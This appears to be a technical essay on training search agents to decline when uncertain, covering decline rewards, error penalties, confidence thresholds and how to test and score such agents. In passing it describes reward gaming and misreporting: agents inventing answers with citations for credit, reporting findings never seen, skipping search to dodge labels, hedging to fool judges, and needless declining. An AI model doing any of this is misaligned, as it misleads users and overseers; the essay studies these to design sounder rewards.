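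The effect on declining is less clear. Under the judge's instructions, an attempt with no citations has a coverage of zero. Suppose an agent identifies a film's director but can't find the birthplace. If it invents one and cites the director's page, it gets credit for half the facts, but if it declines and cites nothing, it gets none. Judging from the scoring rules, the citation score would favour the invention and could outweigh the decline reward. A designer can avoid the problem by asking a declining agent to cite what it did find, or by leaving coverage out of the comparison between declines and wrong answers.

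Coverage also measures only whether the passages contain the needed facts, so it would miss an agent that cites the right page but misreads it. A stricter check would give a judge only the question, the answer and the cited passages, and ask whether the passages establish the answer. It would catch the attempts in which Search-R1 reported findings it had never seen, because Search-R1 had no passages to cite for them.

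Zhang and colleagues seem to have used citation rewards in all their runs, so their results don't show how much the rewards reduced invented answers. In the Curonian example, though, the agent avoided a plausible wrong answer because it needed a source on East Prussia.

### Correct answers from memory

An agent whose search has failed may still know the answer. How often this happens depends on the model and the questions. In Sun and colleagues' data, when the passages lacked the answer, Llama-2-13B still knew it for 43% of questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but for only 8% from Natural Questions. A rule that the agent must always decline after a failed search would therefore lose many correct answers on TriviaQA but few on Natural Questions.

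Sun and colleagues reward an answer from memory if the model reliably knows it. If the model doesn't, they train it to reject even the correct answer, because they think producing correct answers without support may encourage speculation. This makes sense for preference pairs, which contain no error penalty, because a single lucky guess would otherwise look the same as knowledge.

An error penalty makes guesses that are unlikely to be correct score worse on average than declining, so the designer doesn't need to punish lucky guesses separately. The designer can then safely reward correct answers from memory, which isn't safe with a reward that only scores answers as right or wrong.

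The user also needs to know where the answer came from. If the agent says that it found no support and is answering from memory, the user can check the answer before relying on it, and a mistake does less harm.

The reward can treat answers labelled as coming from memory differently from supported ones. Suppose declining earns 0, and a supported answer earns 1 if right and loses 3 if wrong. The agent should then give a supported answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. A labelled answer earns 0.8 if right, because checking it takes effort, and loses only 1 if wrong, so the threshold falls to 1/1.8, or about 56%. The label therefore lets the agent give answers with a chance between 56% and 75% that it would otherwise have to withhold. These values are invented, and a designer should derive them from the harm that a labelled mistake would do.

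The program should check the label against the retrieved passages and penalise an agent that presents an unsupported answer as researched. The same rule has to cover answers given without a search, because otherwise an agent could skip the search to avoid labelling its answer as coming from memory.

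## Using stated or measured confidence instead of a decline reward

The trivia service in the earlier examples has an answer threshold of 20%, and the medical assistant has one of 93%, so only the trivia service should give an answer that has an 80% chance of being right. Training with an error penalty or a decline reward builds one threshold into the model, so a designer has to train another model for a use that needs a different threshold.

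An alternative design leaves declining out of the reward. The agent learns to answer as well as it can, and every answer comes with a *confidence*, an estimated probability that it is right. The operator chooses a threshold, and a program withholds any answer whose confidence falls below it. One model can then serve both uses, and the medical assistant can apply a lower threshold to questions about pharmacy opening hours than to questions about drug interactions.

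The agent can state its confidence in words or numbers, or a program can measure it, for instance by checking how much several answers to the same question agree. Stated confidence needs its own reward, because otherwise the agent has no incentive to report it accurately. The reward can subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An agent with a 70% chance of being right then loses 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%. If a correct answer also earns 1, an agent that has chance *p* of being right and states *p* earns *p*² on average, so it still gains by finding better answers.

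### Whether confidence survives a search

The threshold is useful only if the confidence is accurate, and a search agent's confidence has to be accurate both before and after it searches. *Look It Up* (2025) compared the stated confidence of several proprietary models with and without web search. Confidence matched accuracy reasonably well without search. When the models could search, they answered more questions correctly, but their confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right.

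*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) suggests that agents treat having searched as a sign that they are right, because a web search usually returns results whether or not they support the answer. A tool that runs code, by contrast, reports an error when something breaks. This explanation is consistent with tests in which several agents declined far more often when the search tool reported that it had failed.

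In *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, search consistently helped on questions about macroeconomics and sports but was often neutral or harmful on politics and on science and technology. The paper also cites work in which search improved calibration on general questions. A designer therefore has to measure the effect of search using the agent's own search tool and the kinds of questions it handles.

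Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to correct. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. All three gave figures well above the actual success rate, but the figures were still useful for ranking because higher confidence tended to go with success. A designer can correct such figures by collecting attempts on held-out questions and replacing each stated confidence with the share of answers at that level that were right. Ding and colleagues corrected confidence in memory answers in much this way, but a search agent needs a correction fitted to the confidence it states after searching.

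A correction of this kind can't separate good evidence from misleading evidence if both produce the same confidence. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 100 questions. It has read good passages for 80 of them and is right on 95% of those, but it has read misleading passages for the other 20 and is right on only 10% of those. The corrected confidence is 78% for all 100, which is accurate on average. But the trivia service will still give all 20 answers based on misleading passages, and the medical assistant will withhold all 100 answers, including the 78 correct ones.

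*Deliberative Searcher* (Yin and colleagues, 2026) tries to address the problem in training. Its agent updates its confidence as evidence arrives and is trained for accuracy subject to a constraint on reliability. On the findable question from the earlier examples, a reliable confidence would start at 30%, then rise to 90% if the search succeeded or fall to 15% if it failed. An agent that moved to 90% whenever it received passages would violate such a constraint no matter how many questions it got right. Such constraints generally work through a penalty that increases while the agent violates the constraint and decreases once it complies. The designer still has to decide what counts as reliable, because an agent's average confidence can match its accuracy even when it can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

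### Training for accuracy, then choosing a threshold

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison between this design and a trained decline reward in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They tested only models answering from memory, without search, and leave retrieval and agents to future work.

TAPS trains a model called PreRL with GRPO to produce AccRL, giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Under GRPO this is the same as the right-or-wrong reward, and the prompt doesn't mention declining. The model therefore learns to guess when it is unsure, but this does no harm here because the decision to decline comes afterwards. AccRL writes an answer, a separate estimator scores it, and the program withholds it if the score is below the threshold.

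Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried four estimators of confidence. The first takes the average log-probability of the words in the answer. The second asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "True". The third, *semantic entropy*, samples ten more answers and groups those that mean the same thing. The entropy is zero if all ten agree and rises as their meanings diverge. The fourth is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

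They compared methods at the same *coverage*, the share of questions answered. This matters because a model can reduce its errors by declining at random. At equal coverage, a method can make fewer errors only by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold, and they measured these two effects separately. The example below compares the starting model (PreRL) with TruthRL, the ternary-reward method, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

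| Per 100 questions | PreRL with semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any training or declining | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Declined | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| Wrong answers removed by declining | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Net wrong answers corrected | 0 | 4.5 |
| Wrong answers left | 16.1 | 11.8 |

TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline. Its whole advantage came from answering more questions correctly, which training for accuracy alone could plausibly achieve. The two methods also chose about equally well on average across three models and three question sets, where the starting model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those declined using semantic entropy.

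The next table adds the accuracy-trained model. It gives the share of answers that were wrong, averaged over Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, with each threshold set to match TruthRL's coverage.

| | Coverage | TruthRL | PreRL with probe | AccRL with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47.7% | 28.6% | 34.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6% | 28.1% | 29.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.3% | 24.1% | 29.8% | 25.6% |

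AccRL with a probe (TAPS) made fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three versions of TruthRL with different decline rewards. Its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. All of that gain came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where the gap was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points, which can fairly be read as a tie.

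TAPS did much better against two other methods, R-Tuning and UCPO. R-Tuning uses supervised examples that end in "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and UCPO adjusts the advantages of declines during reinforcement learning. Even the untrained model with a probe had fewer errors on average than either method.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but on the Llama model it often made the model's own signals, including semantic entropy, considerably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe remained more reliable because Zhang, Wang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model. Anyone using the method should refit the probe after every round of training.

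Their comparison tests only how well the scores rank answers. They adjusted each threshold until coverage matched, so the results didn't depend on whether a score of 0.93 meant a 93% chance of being right. A medical assistant that derives its threshold from the harm of an error also needs the recalibration, because it treats the score as a probability.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A separate estimator may not always be necessary. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice versions of factual questions and told them to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. When the researchers varied the threshold, the models used their confidence signals to decide whether to decline, without special training for this.

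The finding that confidence causes the decision, rather than just correlating with it, rests on an intervention. Researchers found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that separated confident answers from unconfident ones. Pushing the activity one way along this direction made the model decline less often, and pushing it the other way had the opposite effect.

These models had four options to choose from and no search tool, so the result doesn't show that an instruction would set a search agent's threshold accurately. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4% of questions when first offered the option. An instruction is easy to try, but a designer should check what threshold the agent actually applies.

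### Declining partway through an attempt

TAPS waits for a finished answer, so it saves no computation when it declines. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) allows declining at every token, the word or part of a word that a model writes in one step. A finished answer earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and declining earns *a*. Before each token, the program estimates the expected reward from carrying on, which here is the chance that the finished answer will be right. If that chance is below *a*, the program stops the model and declines.

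The estimate comes from a small network that takes the model's internal activity as input. To train it, Davidov and colleagues had the model finish many solutions, then labeled every position in each solution by whether that solution was right. The network thus learns how often similar partial solutions turn out to be right.

With perfect estimates, the rule provably never does worse on average than always answering or deciding once before the model starts. It can do worse than a single check at some later position if solutions that looked bad early often recover before that position.

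The experiments used mathematics problems. The table gives the share of each method's answers that were right on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when the method declined 90% of the problems.

| | No declining | Best method deciding before writing | Best method deciding after 100 tokens | Deciding at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

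For every 100 problems, the Phi-3 model that could stop at any token gave 6.4 correct answers instead of 16, and about 80 fewer wrong ones. The Qwen model gave about 56 fewer wrong answers but also 34 fewer correct ones, which is worthwhile only if errors are quite harmful. On easier school problems, where both models were already right nearly 90% of the time, declining 10% raised the accuracy of the remaining answers to 92%.

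When the method declined 10% of problems, letting it stop at any token saved 63–86% of the computation that declining at the outset would have saved. When it declined 90%, the figure was 92–95%. The comparison methods all decided before writing or at one fixed position. A check on the finished answer, as in TAPS, would save no computation but would have more information to use, so these results don't show how much accuracy is lost by stopping early.

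(The paper says that a lower decline reward gives higher accuracy among the answers given. Its own rule and results imply the opposite, since a higher reward makes the model decline more and its remaining answers are then more often right.)

### What paid searches require

Davidov and colleagues didn't test search, and their reward has no per-step penalty. Extending the rule to a search agent requires three changes to the estimate.

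The estimate has to include the error penalty and the penalty for each search still to come. Searches already made don't count, so the label now changes after each search. If an attempt makes three searches, each with a penalty of 0.1, and ends in a correct answer, its label is 0.7 before the first search, 0.8 after it, 0.9 after the second and 1 after the third. If the answer is wrong and *w* is 1, the labels are −1.3, −1.2, −1.1 and −1. The network then has to predict an average reward instead of a probability. Davidov and colleagues give a version of their training method that does this using squared error.

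The estimate also has to account for the option to decline later, but their rule values continuing as if the model will always finish and answer. Suppose one search has failed on the findable question, with *w* = 1, *a* = 0 and *c* = 0.1, and a second search has a 20% chance of success. If the agent will decline after a second failure, the search is worth 0.06. If it will instead guess, with a 15% chance of being right, the search is worth −0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.50. A program using the second figure would stop an agent that should search again.

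Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal when the underlying model is optimal. This result doesn't carry over to search. When a model writes text, each word it picks completely determines what comes next, so a perfect model learns nothing by waiting. But a search can return something the agent couldn't predict, so being able to decline after seeing it is valuable. The remedy is to collect the training attempts from an agent that already declines after failed searches, fit the estimates to those attempts, and repeat as the agent's behavior changes.

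Finally, the program needs to check only before each query and after each result, not at every token, because it can still avoid a charge before a query and has new evidence after a result.

### Compared with a trained decline reward

The evidence clearly favors changing the threshold through a separate decision rather than through the decline reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL with decline rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which should make the model answer only when its confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. In eight of nine cases, coverage (the share of questions answered) varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage was 38.2% with the lowest decline reward and 45.5% with the highest, although a higher decline reward should reduce coverage.

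Other runs used a decline reward much closer to the score for a wrong answer. At −1, the same score as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 it declined far more often, and raising the reward further made little difference. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards would produce such a jump.

AWA-RL controlled its decline rate better than this. The warm-started agent's rate went from 12.5% to 38.3% as γ rose, but each setting needed its own training run. If an estimator is added to a model that already declines, the program can withhold more answers, but it can't recover an answer that the model never wrote.

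The case for a trained reward is stronger for searching. How long an agent should search depends on the same rewards and penalties as whether it should answer, but an agent trained on accuracy alone has learned only one way of searching. If the operator raises the confidence threshold from 20% to 93%, the program withholds more answers, but the agent doesn't look for the extra evidence that would have justified them. Training with the actual rewards and penalties can teach it to look for that evidence.

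An outside rule like Davidov and colleagues' can stop an agent's search early, but it can't make the agent write a good query it wouldn't otherwise have written. A designer who wants to choose the threshold later should therefore train with little or no penalty for searching, so that the agent searches readily, and let the rule stop it earlier where searches take a lot of time or money or where errors do little harm.

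Misleading passages threaten both designs. A passage that raises an agent's confidence in a wrong answer will get that answer past a threshold, but it will probably also make an agent trained with a decline reward less likely to decline. When Kumaran and colleagues intervened to raise a model's internal confidence, the model declined less, which suggests that moving the decision inside the model doesn't protect it from false confidence.

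Misleading search results distort some confidence estimates more than others. If a program measures semantic entropy by drawing ten answers from the same misleading passages, all ten may agree, and the wrong answer will look certain. Repeating the whole attempt ten times, searches included, might reveal disagreement. At three searches per attempt, that adds 30 searches, which at the trivia service's rate of 0.1 each total three times the value of a correct answer. A probe doesn't need these extra searches. If its training attempts include misleading results, it may learn to recognize them. The designer can also refit it when the search tool changes, without retraining the agent. A decline reward can train the agent on the same attempts, but updating what the agent learned means retraining it.

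To match the BAPO agent, a separate estimator on the plain GRPO agent would have to withhold 104 of its 725 answers, and 95 of those (91%) would have to be wrong. The closest case in the TAPS paper is Llama on Natural Questions, where the untrained model, like the plain GRPO agent, was wrong about 49% of the time. Semantic entropy withheld 22.5% of that model's answers, and 77% of those were wrong. The models and tasks differ too much to show that BAPO is better, but the comparison suggests that an estimator may not easily match it.

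A direct comparison would add a probe to an accuracy-trained search agent and test it against BAPO and AWA-RL at equal coverage, with the same starting model, search tool and search limit. The TAPS experiments included neither BAPO nor AWA-RL. It would also be worth testing *Knowing When to Quit*'s rule with a penalty for each search, and both designs on passages chosen to mislead.

*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) isolates the effect of recalibrating an agent's confidence. It records the agent's answers and confidence once for each fixed sequence of evidence, then replays the records with the raw and the recalibrated confidence. Because the evidence is the same in both replays, any difference in when the agent retrieves, how often it answers or how many resources it uses must come from the recalibration. Replay can't isolate the effect of training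 with a decline reward, because the trained agent will have learned to write different queries and must run its own searches.

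## Testing the trained agent

Suppose an agent answers 53% of its test questions correctly and declines 19%. These percentages would be the same whether it declined questions it could never have answered or questions that one more search would have settled. To tell these cases apart, a designer needs four groups of test questions, each with a different desired behavior.

| Part of the test | Desired conduct | Telling error |
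|---|---|---|
| Known from memory | Answer without searching | Searching first, or declining |
| Findable by searching | Search, then answer | Declining, or guessing from memory |
| Findable, but with the evidence removed | Search, then decline | Inventing an answer |
| No answer exists | Decline and say why, or ask for a missing detail | Answering, or using up the search allowance |

An agent that always declines would score perfectly on the last two parts of the test and fail the first two, so the designer has to read all four results together. The right behavior also depends on the rewards and penalties. The hypothetical medical assistant should check a good source even when its memory is 95% reliable, so answering without searching in the first part would be an error for that assistant.

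Asking the user for a detail is different from declining. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a legal assistant about redundancy pay. The assistant finds the right rule, which requires two years of service, and says yes without learning that the employee has worked there for only fourteen months. Asking about length of service would have prevented the mistake, but no question to the user would help an agent find out who will be president in 2075. Baidya's system therefore treats answering, asking and declining as three separate actions. Xie and colleagues' scores count asking as declining, so they don't distinguish an agent that asked a useful question from one that gave up.

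### Building the four parts

To sort the questions, the designer can take an agent trained only for correctness from the same starting model and run it with its search tool on and then off. With 16 attempts each way, these cut-offs are reasonable:

- A question is *known* if at least 14 attempts without search are correct.
- It is *findable* if at most one attempt without search is correct and at least 12 with search are.

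A question that the agent gets right half the time would be classed as known only about once in 500 tries. Questions between the cut-offs should be included in the overall results but not in these two parts, because no single behavior is clearly wrong for them.

Gul and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by looking only at the extremes. They compare how often an agent declines questions its starting model got right in all ten tries with how often it declines questions the model never got right. Both rates are necessary because an agent that asks to search on every question counts as declining 100% of each group, as their OTC agent did on Natural Questions. A question can also fall into the second group by chance, since one with a 10% chance of success fails ten times in a row 35% of the time. The extremes can be rare too, and in 2WikiMultiHopQA the model got only 58 test questions right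 in all ten tries, too few for a comparison.

The sorting of questions applies only to agents built from the same starting model. A larger model can answer from memory some questions that a smaller one has to search for, so the designer has to sort the questions again.

The third part reuses the findable questions with the evidence filtered out, as in Chandradevan and colleagues' tests. The designer should compare the two runs question by question. An agent that answers correctly with the evidence and declines without it is responding to what it finds. One that declines both times is too cautious, and one that answers both times is probably guessing when the evidence is missing.

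A test should pair unanswerable questions with answerable ones on similar subjects, or an agent could score well by declining every question on an unusual subject. Xie and colleagues built their 1,188-question set, OverSearchQA, with this in mind. They collected unanswerable questions from existing sets, read through them, and removed any that a search might make answerable. One of the removed questions asked when the character JJ died in the television series *Outer Banks*, which was unanswerable only while he was still alive in the show.

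For each remaining question, Xie and colleagues used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find the 30 closest matches in HotpotQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They kept candidates of similar length and selected as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones. Some of the original sets already included answerable partners, which make up 290 of the 594.

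| Type | Unanswerable example | Answerable example | Questions of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? | 146 |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? | 192 |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? | 256 |

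The pairing prevents an agent from scoring well by declining every question about tigers or every short question. The wording still differs within a pair because the agent has to notice that 2030 is in the future.

### What the published scores reward

Let *A* be accuracy and *D* the decline rate. Precision is then *A*/(1 − *D*). Liu and colleagues rank agents by a *reliability* score, which moves from precision towards accuracy as the agent declines more:

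reliability = (1 − *D*) × precision + *D* × accuracy = *A*(1 + *D*)

Zhang and colleagues use *RA-F1*, or reliability-aware F1, which is unrelated to the text-overlap score also called F1. It is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy:

RA-F1 = 2 × precision × accuracy / (precision + accuracy) = 2*A* / (2 − *D*)

A simpler score subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, which gives 2*A* + *D* − 1.

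Each of these scores implies an answer threshold, a chance of being correct below which declining raises the score. Suppose an agent with *N* test questions declines one more, which it would have answered correctly with chance *p*. The decline rate *D* rises by 1/*N*, and accuracy *A* falls by *p*/*N* on average. Reliability then changes by about (*A* − *p*(1 + *D*))/*N*, so it rises if *p* is below *A*/(1 + *D*). The same steps give thresholds of *A*/(2 − *D*) for RA-F1 and 0.5 for correct minus wrong.

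AWA-RL's warm-started agent at γ = 0.2 had an accuracy of about 0.53 and a decline rate of about 0.19, which gives these figures:

| | Score | One more decline raises the score if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.63 | 0.53/1.19 = 0.45 |
| RA-F1 | 0.59 | 0.53/1.81 = 0.29 |
| Correct minus wrong | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If this agent has an answer with a 40% chance of being right, declining would raise its reliability and lower its RA-F1.

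For reliability and RA-F1, the threshold also changes with the agent's accuracy. An agent that answers everything and gets 90% right has a threshold of 90% under reliability and 45% under RA-F1. For an agent that gets 20% right, the thresholds are 20% and 10%. The weaker agent can therefore improve its score with much worse guesses, although a wrong answer does the same harm whichever agent gives it. RA-F1's threshold cannot exceed 50%, because *A* is at most 1 − *D*. This makes it a poor guide for the medical assistant, whose threshold is 93%.

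An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much this matters. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct search and answer, ranked its answers by the average log-probability of its output, and converted the least confident ones into declines. They reported accuracy, precision and reliability, from which the other columns follow:

| Declined | Correct | Wrong | Reliability | RA-F1 | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
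| 20% | 36.7% | 43.3% | 0.439 | **0.408** | −0.066 |
| 30% | 34.1% | 35.9% | **0.443** | 0.401 | −0.018 |
| 50% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 0.412 | 0.367 | **0.050** |

Every row uses the same model and the same method of ranking answers, but the best cut-off depends on the score. Of the answers withheld between 20% and 30%, about 26% would have been right, which is below the threshold for reliability at that point (31%) and above the one for RA-F1 (20%).

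Two other scores take account of searching. *Tool productivity*, which Gul and colleagues report, divides the credit for each correct answer by one plus the number of searches, then averages over all questions:

tool productivity = average of (1 if correct, 0 if not) / (1 + searches)

A correct answer scores 1 without a search, 1/2 after one search and 1/3 after two. The first search therefore raises the expected score only if it more than doubles the chance of being right. On HotpotQA, a model with no search tool got 26.5% of the questions right and scored the same. Search-R1 got 56.3% right with three searches per question and scored 14.1%. Declines and wrong answers both score zero, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent declines well.

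A score can also influence published results when it is used to choose which saved copy of an agent to test. Gul and colleagues chose most of their copies by tool productivity. They mention that one run on Natural Questions had produced more accurate copies, which they didn't choose because of this rule. For Search-R1 they chose by accuracy, because choosing by tool productivity gave a much worse copy.

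Xie and colleagues propose *Tokens Per Correctness*, or TPC, for which lower is better:

TPC = total cost / number of correct responses

cost of a question = generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches

A correct response is either a right answer to an answerable question or a decline on an unanswerable one. The factor of 0.25 reflects the lower price of input tokens. The charge of 500 tokens per search appears to be a mistake. At the prices used, $0.60 per million generated tokens and $5 per 1,000 searches, one search costs as much as about 8,300 generated tokens. The published scores therefore understate the cost of searching by a factor of about 17, and a designer who adopts TPC should recalculate the charge from current prices.

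TPC is an average, so it doesn't show how many tokens each additional correct response takes. When Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini one search instead of none, its correct responses rose from 57.4% to 59.85% and its TPC from 722 to 3,527. Each additional correct response therefore used about 69,000 tokens, which cost four cents, before any correction to the search charge. That may be too much for a trivia answer and very little for a medical one, but TPC doesn't account for the value of a right answer or the harm of a wrong one.

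They also measured over-searching directly. For each correct response, they cut the record off after fewer searches and made the model respond with what it had found by then. Six models had averaged 0.62 searches when 0.36 would have been enough. This check works well for questions the model can answer from memory or by searching, but it counts a lucky early guess as sufficient evidence and excludes every search that ended in a wrong response.

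### Counting first, then applying the prices

A test report should give the number of correct, wrong and declined answers for each part, along with the average number of searches. It should count requests for clarification and attempts that ended without a response separately. Readers can calculate any of the scores above from these numbers, but they can't work out the numbers from a single score.

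The designer can then apply the prices of the intended use:

score per question = correct − *w* × wrong + *a* × declined − *c* × searches

where correct, wrong and declined are shares of all questions, and searches is the average per question. The next table applies this to three of Zhang and colleagues' warm-started agents and to an imaginary agent that declines everything. It leaves out search costs and uses the earlier invented prices for the trivia service (*w* = 0.5, *a* = −0.2) and the medical assistant (*w* = 19, *a* = −0.4).

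| | No decline reward | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | Fixed decline reward of 0.60 | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.2% | 52.9% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Wrong | 43.6% | 27.9% | 14.1% | 0% |
| Declined | 1.2% | 19.2% | 42.1% | 100% |
| RA-F1 | 0.556 | **0.585** | 0.550 | 0 |
| Correct minus wrong | 0.12 | 0.25 | **0.30** | 0 |
| Trivia prices | 0.33 | **0.35** | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| Medical prices | −7.74 | −4.85 | −2.41 | **−0.40** |

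The agent trained with the fixed reward ranks last among the trained agents by RA-F1 and first by correct minus wrong. The RA-F1 ranking matches the ranking at the trivia prices because both have a low threshold. At the medical prices, the best choice is to deploy none of these agents, which neither general score would show.

The mix of questions matters as much as the reward values. Xie and colleagues caution that OverSearchQA's questions come from existing benchmarks and may not resemble what users ask. Their prompt inviting the agent to decline raised correct declines on unanswerable questions by 10 points but lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 1.5. On OverSearchQA, where half the questions are unanswerable, that is a net gain of about 4 correct responses per 100. If only 5% of real questions are unanswerable, the prompt causes a net loss of about 1 per 100, and it breaks even at 13%.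 A designer should therefore weight the four parts by how often users are likely to ask each kind of question. The accuracy figure alone also doesn't show whether the lost 1.5 points became declines or errors, which differ greatly in harm.

About 300 questions in each part is a sensible minimum. With that many, an increase in premature declining from 5% to 10% is a little over two standard errors. With 100, the same increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.

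### From symptoms to adjustments

Looking at the four parts separately also helps locate a fault in the reward. If the agent searches less on known questions, the search penalty is working, but if it searches less on findable ones, something is wrong. An overall average could hide this difference.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Declining rises on findable questions | The decline reward is too high or began before the agent could search well; the answer matcher rejects correct answers | Check the matcher first; lower the decline reward or delay it; use a warm start |
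| Searches fall to zero | The search charge is too harsh or began too early | Suspend the charge until accuracy levels off; use a milder charge; use a warm start with varied numbers of searches |
| Every question gets exactly one search | All attempts at a question search once, so training has nothing to compare; the discount is too mild where memory is enough | Use a warm start with varied numbers of searches; run some attempts without the tool; strengthen the discount on known questions |
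| Searches rise on unanswerable questions | Failed attempts pay nothing for their searches; declining earns no more than a wrong answer | Charge failed attempts too, but only alongside a reward for declining; train with some evidence removed; force a decision after several useless results |
| Wrong memory answers increase | The search charge has no error penalty beside it; lucky guesses mark questions as known | Add or raise the error penalty; lower the search charge; require more correct attempts before treating a question as known |

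The evidence for these adjustments is uneven. Warm starts and delayed penalties worked in several published training runs, while the advice to combine penalties for failed attempts with rewards for declining is based on arithmetic. Each adjustment can also cause another symptom. For example, a larger error penalty should reduce wrong answers from memory, but it may make the agent decline more questions whose answers it could find by searching. The designer should change one reward or penalty at a time, starting from the same saved copy of the agent, and repeat all four parts after each change.

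### Errors in the test itself

Exact matching can lower every score and also distort comparisons between methods. Liu and colleagues graded the same methods on HotpotQA twice, once with a language model as judge and once by exact match. All three rows use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| | Model judge | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves once, then answers | 49.6% | 31.9% |
| Searches when prompted, no training | 51.5% | 19.5% |
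| Searches after GRPO training | 60.0% | 44.0% |

Exact matching reverses the ranking of the two untrained methods. It also makes training appear to add 24.5 points of accuracy, compared with 8.5 under the judge. This is probably because training for text overlap taught the agent to write short answers in the expected form, and exact matching counts this as knowledge.

Model judges also make mistakes. Xie and colleagues found that three judges agreed with each other on 92.3% of decisions about whether a reply was a decline. But when one person graded 100 replies to unanswerable questions, the main judge agreed with that person on only 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labeled the reply a decline and the person didn't. Judges may share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Here the bias raises the agent's score, because declining is the correct response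 to an unanswerable question. This check used only one person and replies from one model, so a designer should repeat it with replies from the agent under test.

Hedged replies are the hardest to grade. For answerable questions, Xie and colleagues instruct the judge to accept a right answer followed by "I'm not sure". For unanswerable questions, they list "I am not sure" as an example of declining, but also tell the judge not to credit a reply that mentions doubts and still tries to answer. The grade therefore depends heavily on how the judge weighs the doubt against the attempt. An agent that attached a doubt to every answer could gain credit on both kinds of question without ever deciding whether to answer.

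A designer can close this gap by requiring the agent to end with either an answer or a decline in a fixed form, and by grading every question as correct, wrong or declined. A reply that names one answer should count as an answer, however much it hedges. If the agent may label answers as coming from memory, the test should count those separately and score them with their own rewards and penalties.

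Reference answers also go out of date. OverSearchQA gives Qatar as the location of the last World Cup, but the 2026 tournament in North America has made that answer wrong. Scoring against it would penalize an agent that finds the current hosts on the web and reward one that relies on outdated knowledge. Questions labeled unanswerable can also become answerable, as the one about JJ did. Each question should include the date it was last checked, and the search collection should date from about the same time.

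Results from a fixed copy of Wikipedia may not carry over to the web. Xie and colleagues ran six models, none of them trained for this test, on four sources:

| Source | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct declines on unanswerable questions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 copy | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 copy | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
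| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

Live search found slightly more answers but led to fewer correct declines than the 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The differences are modest, but an agent that learned when to decline from one collection may be more sensitive to a change of source. The designer should compare agents on saved search results, so that they all see the same pages, and then test the chosen agent on the live web. For the part of the test with its evidence removed, the filter has to screen live results as they arrive. The filter should also block copies of the test questions, which are often public.

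Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect the result. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of up to nine turns, always ending with the same test questions. The model became less likely to decline an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones, while its rate of correct declines stayed steady or rose slightly after a run of unanswerable ones. The main test should therefore start a new conversation for each question. A second test should place unanswerable questions after several ordinary ones, because users are likely to reach them that way.
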